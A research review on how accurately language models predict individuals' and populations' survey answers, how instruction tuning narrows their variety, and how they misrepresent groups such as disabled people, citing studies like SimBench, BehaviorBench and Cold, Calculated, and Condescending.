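More detailed personas improve the match, but from a very low base. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a participant's full record, which covered personality, cognitive tests and economic preferences. Other models given the full record, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2% and 3.4%. All of these models are at least a year old, and current ones may do better.

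Fine-tuning (further training) on people's survey answers raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers in the Megastudy from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the person-by-item signal that the model recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7, and in Twin-2K-500 the signal fell from 5.7 to 0.5 for a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned models' answers varied more, but the variation had less to do with the people the models were supposed to represent.

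Fine-tuning has worked better on a larger scale. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments from a collection with about 288,000 records of individuals. Chiron predicted people's withheld answers and choices with 50.4% accuracy, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for frontier models, and its advantage extended to subjects left out of its prediction training. A model can score well on this measure by knowing the common answer, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the gain came from knowing individuals.

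In another test, which measures accuracy about individuals more directly, Ye and colleagues had models estimate traits such as anxiety for many people and compared the estimates with those people's own questionnaire scores. A model can't do well on this test by giving everyone the same value. Chiron's estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with the questionnaire scores, or roughly 15% of the variance. The frontier models averaged 0.32 to 0.35, or roughly 10% to 12%. Models can infer something about individuals from their writing and answers, and training can improve this, but most of the differences between people remain unexplained.

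### Why the two results are compatible

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested whether a model can predict which life most people prefer. Ahn and colleagues tested whether it can predict who departs from the average, and in which direction. A model could get a perfect score on the first test and zero on the second. The studies' results agree where they overlap. GPT-4.1's average answers in the Megastudy correlated at 0.77 with the human averages for each item, so it predicted fairly well what people in general think. Personal details barely improved GPT-5.4's predictions, as one would expect of a model that predicts the majority's wishes much better than it predicts how individuals differ.

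This is also why GPT-5.4 can predict someone's choice better than another person's choice does. The other person's answer reflects their own tastes and random noise, which don't help predict anyone else's answer, and a prediction near the average leaves both out. Patients' relatives had the same difficulty in the stroke study, where always predicting the most common answer was more accurate than their predictions on every question.

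Averages also account for much of the success of *digital twins*, models that imitate a particular person from a long record of their answers. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the original Twin-2K-500 twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. The twins also reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested. Park and colleagues reported a similar relative accuracy, 85%, for twins built from interviews and other self-reports by about 1,000 people. On this scale, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), 100% would mean that a twin matches a person's answers as well as the person does two weeks later.

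Predictions can reach percentages this high without capturing what distinguishes one person from another, because most answers to most questions lie fairly close to the average answer. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the Twin-2K-500 evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, while predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6%.

The averages are still useful. If 80% of people want the same thing, a model that guesses it first will serve most people well. Someone who wants something unusual has to tell the model, and their demographic details are a poor substitute for doing so.

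### Predicting whole populations

If models are better at averages than at individuals, they might still be useful for describing populations. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries and had 45 models predict what share of a group would give each answer. Their score compares the model's prediction $Q$ with the human answers $P$ and with a uniform guess $U$, which treats every answer as equally common:

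$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If 80% of people say yes to a question and 20% say no, the uniform guess of 50–50 misplaces 30% of the answers. A model that predicts 62% yes misplaces 18% and scores 40. So does a model that predicts 98% yes, since it is equally far off in the other direction. (In practice, SimBench divides by the average distance across a dataset, not the distance for each question.)

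The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Its predictions were better than a uniform guess, but on average they were still closer to that guess than to people's real answers. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than the uniform guess. Scores varied widely by subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on American opinion polls and −19 on ratings of jokes. Scores also fell when models had to predict the answers of a specific group, especially one defined by religious practice.

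Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They compared 13 models before and after this training. It improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but made models worse on the questions that divided people most. They argue that instruction tuning rewards a model for settling on one good answer, whereas a raw text predictor has to allow for everything people might say.

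Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so the SimBench scores are weak evidence about current models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, on different tasks. In one task, models predicted how people had answered a personality questionnaire with five options per question. The highest accuracy was 32.4% when models were given only a person's demographics and 49.0% when they were given all of the person's other answers. Personality questionnaires include several questions about the same traits, which makes predicting from other answers easier than most tasks, but the difference still shows how much more informative a person's own answers are than their demographics.

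GPT-4.1, released in 2025, scored 29.2% and 46.4% on the same two tasks, so newer models have gained only about three percentage points. Progress looks similarly slow in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), where GPT-5 models averaged 59.9 on a simulation score, compared with 57.0 for GPT-4.1 models. Smaller models often beat larger ones in that study, although SimBench found that simulation improves with size. Models have improved much faster at mathematics and programming than at predicting survey answers.

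Newer models' answers still vary less than people's. Across nine tasks, the general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined most closely produced between 53% and 70% of the human spread. Claude Opus 5 had the most accurate averages of this group but also the narrowest spread, so choosing a model for its averages can mean hiding disagreement. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 93% of the human spread but was among the worst at predicting individuals. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models themselves, which improved the distributions by 46% to 63% and the individual predictions by 4% to 12%.

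Simulated shoppers show the same narrowing. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compared them with roughly 268,000 people who had reviewed products on Amazon. Simulations given a real person's history ranked products quite well, with an accuracy between 0.72 and 0.85, but together they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the range of real people's preferences. A company testing products on such shoppers could find out what is popular but would probably miss most niche tastes.

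Simulating a population's average answers may require only a coarse label, such as the country's name. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used two small open models to simulate respondents from 30 European countries on 42 survey questions. When the backstory contained only three demographic details, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and richer profiles brought no consistent further improvement. The models seemed to rely on one assumption about each country, regardless of the other details in the profile. Their predictions for individuals were almost useless, and averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave better estimates of a country's attitudes than the models did. Larger models may well do better than these two, which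 are old and have only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Questions nobody has polled before

A model may do well on popular polls by remembering results it has read online, so new questions are a better test of whether it can infer what people think. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), pollsters and market researchers submitted their own questions, including one about which animals people thought they could beat in an unarmed fight. The survey company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults the questions, and GPT-5.2 answered them as 2,000 personas with the same demographics, politics and 2024 vote.

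On questions with a single answer, the model's percentages were off by 14.5 points on average. In an earlier study by the company, simulated samples had come within four points on frequently asked political questions. The error was smallest for politics, at 12.1 points, and largest for health care, at 23.4. It varied more between individual questions. The model was off by only 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, which divides Americans along party lines, but by 30 points on people's experiences of inadequate medical care. When people could tick several boxes, the simulated people never chose many popular options, including one that 40% of real people had chosen.

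Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Its method may also have understated the model's accuracy. The model answered each question separately as each persona, and Hu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do better when asked to state the percentages directly. Still, errors of this size are too large for most purposes, and the method alone does not easily explain the differences between topics, since it was the same for all of them.

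The life stories suggest that novelty isn't the main problem. GPT-5.4 had no published results to draw on there either, yet it predicted the majority's choices well. People have written so much about love, work, money and death that the model had plenty of evidence about what makes a life appealing. But the age, income and vote of a particular 39-year-old man in Florida hardly reveal whether he has received poor medical care. Models should therefore do better on new questions about widely discussed wishes than on questions about what has happened to someone.

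A model's guess can also be useful because it is available before anyone has collected data. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) compared models with a statistical predictor trained on people's answers about their own health. The predictor's correlation with people's answers was about 0.33 after training on 100 answers, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000. GPT-5-mini, a small model, reached 0.44 without seeing any answers, nearly matching the predictor trained on 1,000. Health may be a favourable case, because it is closely tied to age and income. The advantage disappears once researchers have collected enough answers, so a model's guesses would be most valuable for groups that are hard to survey, provided it predicts their answers as well as it predicts everyone else's.

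## Do the guesses get worse when a group has written little about itself?

The guesses do seem to get worse. Researchers have found larger errors for several groups that write little online or that others write about a great deal. It is harder to show that missing text causes these errors, because the groups often differ from others in ways that would make them hard to predict anyway.

When a group has written little about itself, a model's guesses about its members could get worse in several ways. The model could learn outsiders' views of the group in place of the members' own. It could learn a picture of one typical member and miss how much members vary. Or it could fill the gap with what it has learned about people whose lives are better documented.

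### When outsiders write most of the text

Take an invented example. A model's training data contain 1,000 passages about whether blind people prefer to travel with a sighted companion. Outsiders wrote 900 of them, and 70% of those say yes. Blind people wrote the other 100, and 20% of those say yes. A model that learns only how often each view appears will put the probability of "yes" at

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.65$$

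As an estimate of what blind writers say, 65% is 45 percentage points too high. More text with the same mix of writers wouldn't help, since it would only increase the model's confidence in 65%. If blind people had written half of the passages, the estimate would be 45%.

A model can do better than this if it can tell who is writing. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a pretrained model as a mixture of the people who wrote its training data:

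$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $u$ is what comes next, and $z$ is the state of the person speaking, including their beliefs and goals. The model in effect weights each possible speaker by how well they fit the text so far. The invented example has two kinds of speaker, and the weights of 90% and 10% apply only when the text gives no hint about its author. If a passage opens with a complaint about cleaners moving the writer's shoes, a good model should give more weight to the writer being blind. If that weight rises to 80%, the model's estimate falls to 30% (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2).

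Text written by outsiders does the most damage when the model can't distinguish it from text by the group's own members, and a bare label like "a blind person" may not help much with that. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, point out that web text rarely comes with a record of its author's identity, and that outsiders may name a group at least as often as its members do. They think this affects both groups that seldom name themselves and groups that others often discuss. White Americans seldom mention their own race, so other people may write much of the text that does, while non-binary people and people with impaired vision are often discussed by others.

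### Do models sound like blind people or like sighted people imitating them?

Wang and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 on four models, the strongest being GPT-4. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, some members of the group answered questions as themselves, and people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then gave the models the same questions and told them to speak from the perspective of a member, such as a person with impaired vision.

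The researchers then checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more. They compared four models on six measures of similarity, ranging from shared words to positions on a five-point scale, for a total of 24 comparisons per question. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two others were about political topics such as immigration or health care. The table shows how often a model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

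| Identity given to the model | Life in American society (24 comparisons) | Political questions (48 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| White person | 23 | 15 |

On the political questions, the models also sounded more like outsiders in just over half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. The effect disappeared in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, where identity made little difference to anybody's answers. The researchers used these tasks only for race and gender, so the results don't show whether the same is true for disability. The counts are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the six measures were applied to the same answers and are therefore not independent tests.

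In one example of the problem, GPT-4, speaking as a person with impaired vision, said that it might see immigration differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Most blind people asked about immigration would probably answer without mentioning their sight.

But this answer also suggests an explanation unrelated to who wrote the training data. The models and the human imitators were playing a role, while the participants with impaired vision were just answering a question. Anyone told to speak as a blind person may mention blindness to show that they are following the instruction. Wang and colleagues deleted explicit identity words before comparing the answers, but that wouldn't remove a remark about not seeing the border.

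Kang and colleagues found the same habit without using any demographic labels. They gave simulated travellers a list of preferences and had them chat with a travel assistant. Travellers played by assistant-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for raw text predictors. Part of the gap exists because the assistant-trained models repeated the wording they were given, which is easier to detect than a paraphrase. When the travel assistant asked "how are you doing today?", a person replied that they were fine, but an assistant-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. A model that treats every detail of a description as something to mention will make simulated blind people talk about blindness far too much, whatever it has read about them.

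Both explanations predict that a subtler cue would help. When Wang and colleagues replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers did usually move closer to those of Black participants. The same was true for Black women. But a name doesn't indicate that someone is blind, so for disability a developer would need another cue, such as a passage the person has written.

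### Tests of newer models

The closest tests of newer models address slightly different questions. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions as people from 15 groups defined by race and gender. The descriptions were least varied for non-binary personas. Those for Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were also less varied than those for other ethnic groups, and had more words that set them apart from descriptions for white personas. Every prompt was in English, but up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups. Presenting the persona's details as an interview, or using a surname instead of a label, reduced these problems. The study didn't compare the texts with self-descriptions by real people, so it shows stereotyping but not whose view of the group the models had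 picked up.

The same study contains evidence against a simple link between marginalisation and error. When the models answered opinion polls, their answers were closest to the real ones for Black Americans and furthest for white Americans. In the best model, the average distance from the real distribution of answers was 0.12 for Black Americans and about 0.15 for white Americans, compared with 0.25 for random answers. But Black Americans have written a great deal about themselves, so this is better evidence about marginalised groups than about groups that have written little about themselves.

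For disability, the nearest comparison is *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026). It compares Reddit posts by disabled people with social media posts that GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral wrote as people with conditions such as blindness, cerebral palsy and depression. The models' posts were much too cheerful and left out many of the difficulties that real users described.

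One would expect the opposite if models had simply absorbed the low expectations that most doctors hold. But outsiders also write many inspiring stories about disabled people overcoming the odds, and training as a polite assistant may make a model upbeat about anything. The people who post about disability on Reddit may also be having a harder time than those who don't. Bombieri and colleagues mention another study in which models filled in questionnaires as disabled people and gave themselves less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. So the same kind of persona can seem too happy in one format and stereotypically unfortunate in another.

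To test the model's standpoint more directly, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, had five models write scripts set in ten countries, in which a reporter interviews local people. Another model judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider. It judged the reporter to be an outsider in about 11% of the scripts set in the United States and 83% of those set in Papua New Guinea. Giving ChatGPT relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit didn't narrow the gap, so a lack of facts may not be the whole cause.

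Instructions about fairness narrowed the gap, but mostly by turning the reporter into an outsider everywhere. ChatGPT's share of outsider scripts rose from 0% to 49% for the United States and from 81% to 100% for Papua New Guinea. This treats the countries more equally but brings the model no closer to a Papua New Guinean point of view. The original scripts also may not have been wrong, since a reporter may sensibly ask basic questions if the audience knows little about the country.

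### A model can still beat a single member of the group

A model that lacks an insider's experience isn't always a worse judge than an insider. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to guess what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared the guesses with how members of each group had rated the comments themselves. One guess from a GPT model was more accurate on average than one person's guess, even if that person belonged to the group. For women, the model's guess was about as accurate as an average of three to five women's own ratings.

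Some arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose 40% of women find a comment toxic. One woman can only say yes or no, so as an estimate of the group's percentage her answer is off by either 60 or 40 points. The average squared error is

$$0.4 \times 0.6^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.24$$

If the group's true average is 40%, a model that guesses 60% is off by 20 points, a squared error of 0.04. Averaging five women's answers would reduce their expected squared error to 0.048, still slightly worse than the model's. Each woman knows her own mind perfectly, but the error is measured against the group's average answer.

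The advantage seems to shrink for rarer groups. In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, GPT-OSS-120B made larger errors for more specific groups, and generally for less common ones too. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because narrower groups contain fewer raters. This makes the "true" percentage less certain, so even a perfect model would appear to make larger errors.

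This objection has less force against another of the study's results. People were significantly better than most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's reactions to particular comments would differ. Letting models reason first often made their predictions worse, especially for non-binary people. Amin and colleagues attribute this to models shifting from predicting how people would react to judging whether a comment is toxic by some general standard. A model that does this will make its largest errors for groups whose judgments differ most from that standard.

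### Why members of a group end up sounding alike

All four models that Wang and colleagues tested gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, and one of them uses both "he" and "they".

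Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn to predict text, which rewards them for producing likely words. This explanation is questionable. Suppose that 70% of the passages about some topic say X and 30% say Y, and that a model gives X a probability of $q$. Its average penalty in training is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ is 0.7. At $q = 0.99$ it more than doubles, to 1.39. This training therefore penalizes a model for giving the minority view too little probability, and with enough text the model should learn how common each view is.

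The evidence points more strongly to instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Kang and colleagues compared seven open models before and after instruction tuning. On a measure where 1 means a model's text is statistically indistinguishable from human text, the larger raw models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections of conversations. The assistant versions scored well below that, and their replies were more alike. In a similar comparison, Amin and colleagues found that instruction tuning cut the variation in a model's estimates roughly tenfold and generally made the estimates less accurate on average. These results fit the earlier finding that instruction tuning hurts predictions most on divisive questions. Reward models that average many raters' preferences may be part of the reason.

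Wang and colleagues' explanation may still hold for small groups, because a text predictor can at best reproduce the variety in the text, which may be less than the variety in the group. The example with X and Y leaves this out. If a dozen confident travellers wrote most of the in-group text about travelling blind, the model will learn to write like them. A real model also has limited capacity. A distinction between two kinds of blind traveller that matters in one passage out of a billion hardly affects the model's overall score, so training does little to teach it. Kang and colleagues used only English conversations and leave open which populations are poorly represented after pretraining.

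Adding randomness doesn't restore the missing variety. Developers can raise a setting called temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. Wang and colleagues raised it for GPT-4 until the text turned into nonsense, and even then the answers varied less in meaning than people's did.

Using a larger model doesn't necessarily help either. Of the models that Lutz and colleagues tested, Llama-3.3-70B was the largest but among the worst at reproducing the spread of opinion. It was often right about which answer to a poll question was the most popular, but in 88% of cases it gave one answer a probability above 99.9%, which left almost none for the answers other people chose.

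### Familiar patterns in unfamiliar lives

A model that knows little about a group still has to answer, and may apply what it has learned about other people. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) looked for this using the World Values Survey, an international study of people's attitudes. They took 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries, described each person's income, health, education, country and other details to four models, and asked how satisfied the person was with life on a scale from 0 to 10.

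The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while a simple regression trained on other respondents' answers was off by 1.37. Three of the four models gave far too much weight to education, and all four gave too little to income and to how free people felt.

The models also underestimated the differences between countries. Among people with similar characteristics, average satisfaction by country ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. They underestimated how satisfied people are in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and how dissatisfied people are in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

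Errors were larger in countries with low incomes and little internet use. Missing text could explain this, but so could other differences between countries. Every method in the study, including the regression, made its largest errors for people who were very dissatisfied with their lives, and poor countries probably have more of them. A model whose guesses stay near the middle of the scale would do badly in those countries however much text it was trained on. Income, internet use and general development also rise together, so a comparison of countries can't easily separate their effects. The part of the error that people's characteristics didn't explain was larger in poorer and less connected countries for three of the models, but not for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

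The models' treatment of income is better evidence that they apply one pattern to everybody. Life satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in richer ones, presumably because extra money makes more difference to someone who has little. All four models predicted almost the same rise in both, so they seem to have learned a single figure for the effect of income and used it everywhere.

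Pataranutaporn and colleagues then tested how models extend what they know to new cases. They used invented facts, which couldn't have been in the training data. One set of fake research papers linked hearing unicorn voices to higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction. They gave the models these papers and had them predict the satisfaction of people with traits that the papers didn't mention but that fell between these two in meaning, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

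Predictions from GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually from the happy end to the unhappy end as the wording moved from unicorns towards dinosaurs. The shift reversed when the researchers swapped the two claims, and it did not appear with papers about unrelated inventions. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but the effect was too small to be statistically significant.

The researchers call this semantic generalisation and conclude that models rely on similar wording instead of understanding the concepts. The claim about wording is better supported than the claim about understanding, because a person who had read only those papers might make the same guesses with nothing else to go on. The researchers also put the false claims into the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show directly how the models came to misjudge Ethiopians. But it does suggest how models could go wrong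 about scarce experiences. "Free time" means roughly the same thing to most people who write about it online, but something very different to a prisoner who spends most of the day in a cell. A model that generalises from the wording would probably treat the two as alike.

### Correcting a model with one fact

If a model's mistake comes from a missing fact, supplying the fact should help. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were at least about as satisfied with their lives as similar Americans. They told it that people in Sub-Saharan Africa are, on average, less satisfied than people elsewhere. Its predictions for all four countries then dropped significantly below the American level and came much closer to what people there had reported, although a gap remained.

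The added fact also changed Claude's predictions for countries it didn't mention, including some in Latin America, and Claude seemed to give different weight to characteristics such as income and health. A developer who corrects a model about one group therefore needs to recheck its predictions for other groups. The method also requires survey data about the group being corrected, so it can't help with the groups about whom least is known.

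A single statistic also can't replace detailed local knowledge. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared model-made personas with real people on culturally specific questions about Bangladesh, and every model did much worse than the people.

### Does describing the person help?

A developer could describe the person in more detail instead of adding facts about a region, so that the model relies less on a familiar type. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, using the American part of the World Values Survey. Two small open models answered 31 questions for more than 2,300 respondents, once without any description and once with up to eight details, such as age, education, income and religion. The table shows how often the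 models gave the respondent's actual answer. Random guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

| Respondents | Llama-2-13B, no description | Llama-2-13B, persona | Qwen3-4B, no description | Qwen3-4B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37.0% | 36.6% | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| White | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 40.7% |
| Black | 33.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Higher education | 38.4% | 37.5% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
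| Lower education | 32.9% | 36.2% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| Low income | 34.7% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 38.5% |

Persona prompting made almost no difference overall, which is unsurprising given how little one can tell about individuals from demographic details. But both models' default answers fitted white and highly educated Americans better than Black and less educated ones, and the persona descriptions narrowed these gaps. With Llama, the gap between the most and least educated fell from 5.5 percentage points to 1.3.

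Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that personas may distort small groups, because the largest changes tended to occur there. For example, Llama's accuracy for people who had never had a job fell from 39.2% to 30.6%. But results for small groups can rise or fall by chance, so the improvement for respondents with little education, of whom there were only 45, is also uncertain. The two models are also far weaker than current ones. The fairest reading is that a description can move a model away from its default person, but nobody can tell in advance whether a particular small group will benefit.

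### Few studies include the groups in question

Researchers would know more if they tested marginalised groups more often. Only 22% of the 211 papers that Sen and colleagues reviewed included any gender group other than men and women. Of the 211 papers, 29% concluded that models represent people well, 34% that they do so partly and 32% that they don't. The papers with favourable conclusions were the vaguest about whom they had studied. Among those that judged models representative on race, 47% didn't list the racial groups they had tested, compared with 9% of those that reached a negative conclusion. Of the papers that named no target population, 45% reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 11% of those that studied the whole world.

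Few papers found that models represent disability well, relative to how many studied it. This only suggests that models do worse for disabled people, because Sen and colleagues recorded each paper's overall conclusion, not its result for each group. They also counted a paper as favourable if it reduced a model's bias, and their search ended in December 2024. Papers that tested marginalised groups more often reached a negative conclusion, but this may be partly because researchers who expect a problem have more reason to include the people it would affect.

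These studies show only a correlation between scarce in-group text and poor guesses, because none of them changed how much a group had written and measured the effect. The strongest causal evidence is about what happens after pretraining. Comparing the same model before and after assistant training shows that this training reduces variety, and adding a fact to a prompt shows that missing information accounts for some errors.

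A direct test would be to train two copies of a small model on the same data, but with all text by blind people removed for one copy, and have both predict what blind people choose. A third copy could be trained without sighted people's writing about blind people. If the first two copies did equally well, the errors would have another cause, perhaps assistant training or the model's habit of acting out a label such as "blind person". Until someone runs such a test, developers can't assume that adding more writing by blind people to the training data would fix a model that misjudges them.

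## What do models get wrong about what disabled people want?

Researchers often study disability and language models without asking disabled people what they want. Some studies examine how models describe disabled people, and others grade how useful models' answers are. Only a few have disabled people judge the answers. Those few provide the most direct evidence about preferences, because a disabled person can find a kind description irritating or a highly graded answer useless.

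### How models describe disabled people

Bombieri and colleagues found that models sounded much too cheerful when they wrote posts as disabled people. They collected 360 of these posts from each of three models. A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive, but rated 53% of about 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people as negative. Another program that detects signs of depression found none in GPT-4o mini's posts, even when the model was writing as a person with depression.

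Some of the gap may come from the task, because the researchers told the models to introduce themselves on social media, which encourages a cheerful tone. Much of the cheerfulness also seems to be a general tendency, because the models were almost always positive even when they wrote as a person with no stated disability.

The models used more words about careers, food and adventure when writing posts as people with no stated disability, and more words like "inclusion", "accessible" and "proud" when writing as disabled people. Yet among words with emotional associations, "job" was the one that most distinguished real disabled people's posts from the models' versions. A model that associates disability with advocacy more than with work might leave career advice out of an answer to a disabled person who badly wants a job, though the study didn't test this.

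### When a question mentions a disability

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared 21 models' answers to 234 neutral questions with their answers to nine versions of each question about different types of disability. For example, a neutral question might ask how parents can support children's education at home, and one of its versions might ask how parents can support children with vision impairments. The researchers scored the tone of the answers with a list of positive and negative words, and had another language model grade their quality. The table shows how often the answer about disability scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the neutral question.

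| Disability in the question | Lower score for tone | Lower score for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 67.4% | 42.2% |
| Mobility | 61.6% | 42.1% |
| Speech | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| Vision | 51.5% | 37.0% |
| Learning | 49.3% | 37.1% |
| Mental health and behaviour | 43.7% | 37.2% |

By the paper's own formula, the first figure means that 67% of answers about hearing impairments scored lower than neutral ones. The paper describes these answers as over 67% more negative, but the figure doesn't measure how much lower they scored. If a neutral answer scores 0.80, an answer about deafness counts as worse whether it scores 0.76 or 0.10.

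These shares also need a baseline. If mentioning a disability made no difference, chance would lower about as many scores as it raised, so somewhat under half of the answers would count as worse. The tone of answers about hearing was worse clearly more often than that, but the tone of answers about mental health may not have been. Quality is harder to interpret because the grades ran from 1 to 10 and many pairs probably tied, so even 42% could reflect a real decline. When Panda and colleagues compared the average quality of one model's answers about vision with that of its neutral answers, they found a clear drop.

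A lower score for tone is weak evidence of bias. Good advice about a deaf child's schooling, for example, may have to mention barriers and difficulties, and those words lower its score when tone is measured with a word list. The factual mistakes are more worrying. Asked about hearing impairments, Llama-3.1-8B suggested Braille and screen readers, which don't help most deaf people. Asked about visual impairments, it suggested accommodations for wheelchair users. Another answer recommended a nonexistent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* summarizes a three-month study in which researchers documented their own use of generative AI and also received inaccurate and impractical advice about accessibility.

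Larger models made fewer factual mistakes, though their tone was no better. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones probably confuse deafness with blindness less often. The questions may differ from what disabled people would ask, because a language model generated them.

Models can also leave some disabled people out of their answers. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible, and checked which of nine types of disability each answer covered. On average, the models covered between 3.9 and 5.7 of the nine. Most answers dealt with vision, hearing and mobility, but models rarely covered speech impairments in more than 30% of their answers. A town planner who relied on such advice might install ramps and captions without considering visitors who speak through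 a device.

But covering more disabilities doesn't always make an answer better. Dash and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, or several hundred words, and someone with little time may prefer two detailed suggestions to nine brief ones. GPT-4.1, which had the broadest coverage, also drafted the questions and judged the answers. The researchers used a second model to check the judging, but this doesn't rule out an advantage for GPT-4.1.

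Models can also repair websites that are hard for disabled people to use. Dash and colleagues cite a study in which 84% of the websites that ChatGPT built had many accessibility problems, but ChatGPT could fix 70% of its own violations of accessibility standards and 73% of those in other people's code. Such repairs could help many people who never use a chatbot. However, *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026), a review of more than 30 studies, found that researchers often evaluated such tools without involving disabled users, who can find a page tiresome to use even when it meets a technical standard.

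### What disabled people think of the answers

For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models rate 200 social media comments, most of which were ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). The table shows the average ableism rating from each group and model, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rater | 175 ableist comments | 25 other comments |
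|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |

On the ableist comments, Llama and GPT-4 came closer to disabled people's average rating than non-disabled people did. But as with survey answers, an accurate average can hide errors about particular cases. The researchers also asked how toxic the comments were, meaning how likely they were to drive people out of a discussion. Llama's average toxicity rating was 6.9, close to disabled people's 7.1. But the correlation between its ratings of individual comments and theirs was only 0.48, so they often disagreed about which comments were most toxic.

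The models had the most trouble with insults that sound like compliments. Disabled people gave an average toxicity rating of 9.67 to a comment that called autism a gift that makes you smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. The models could also rate a comment too high. Disabled people gave an average ableism rating of 1.33 to a comment objecting to a slur against people with dwarfism, while Claude gave it 6.6. A moderator who relied on Claude's rating might delete a disabled person's complaint about abuse. The ratings of single comments are uncertain, however, because on average only six or seven disabled people rated each one.

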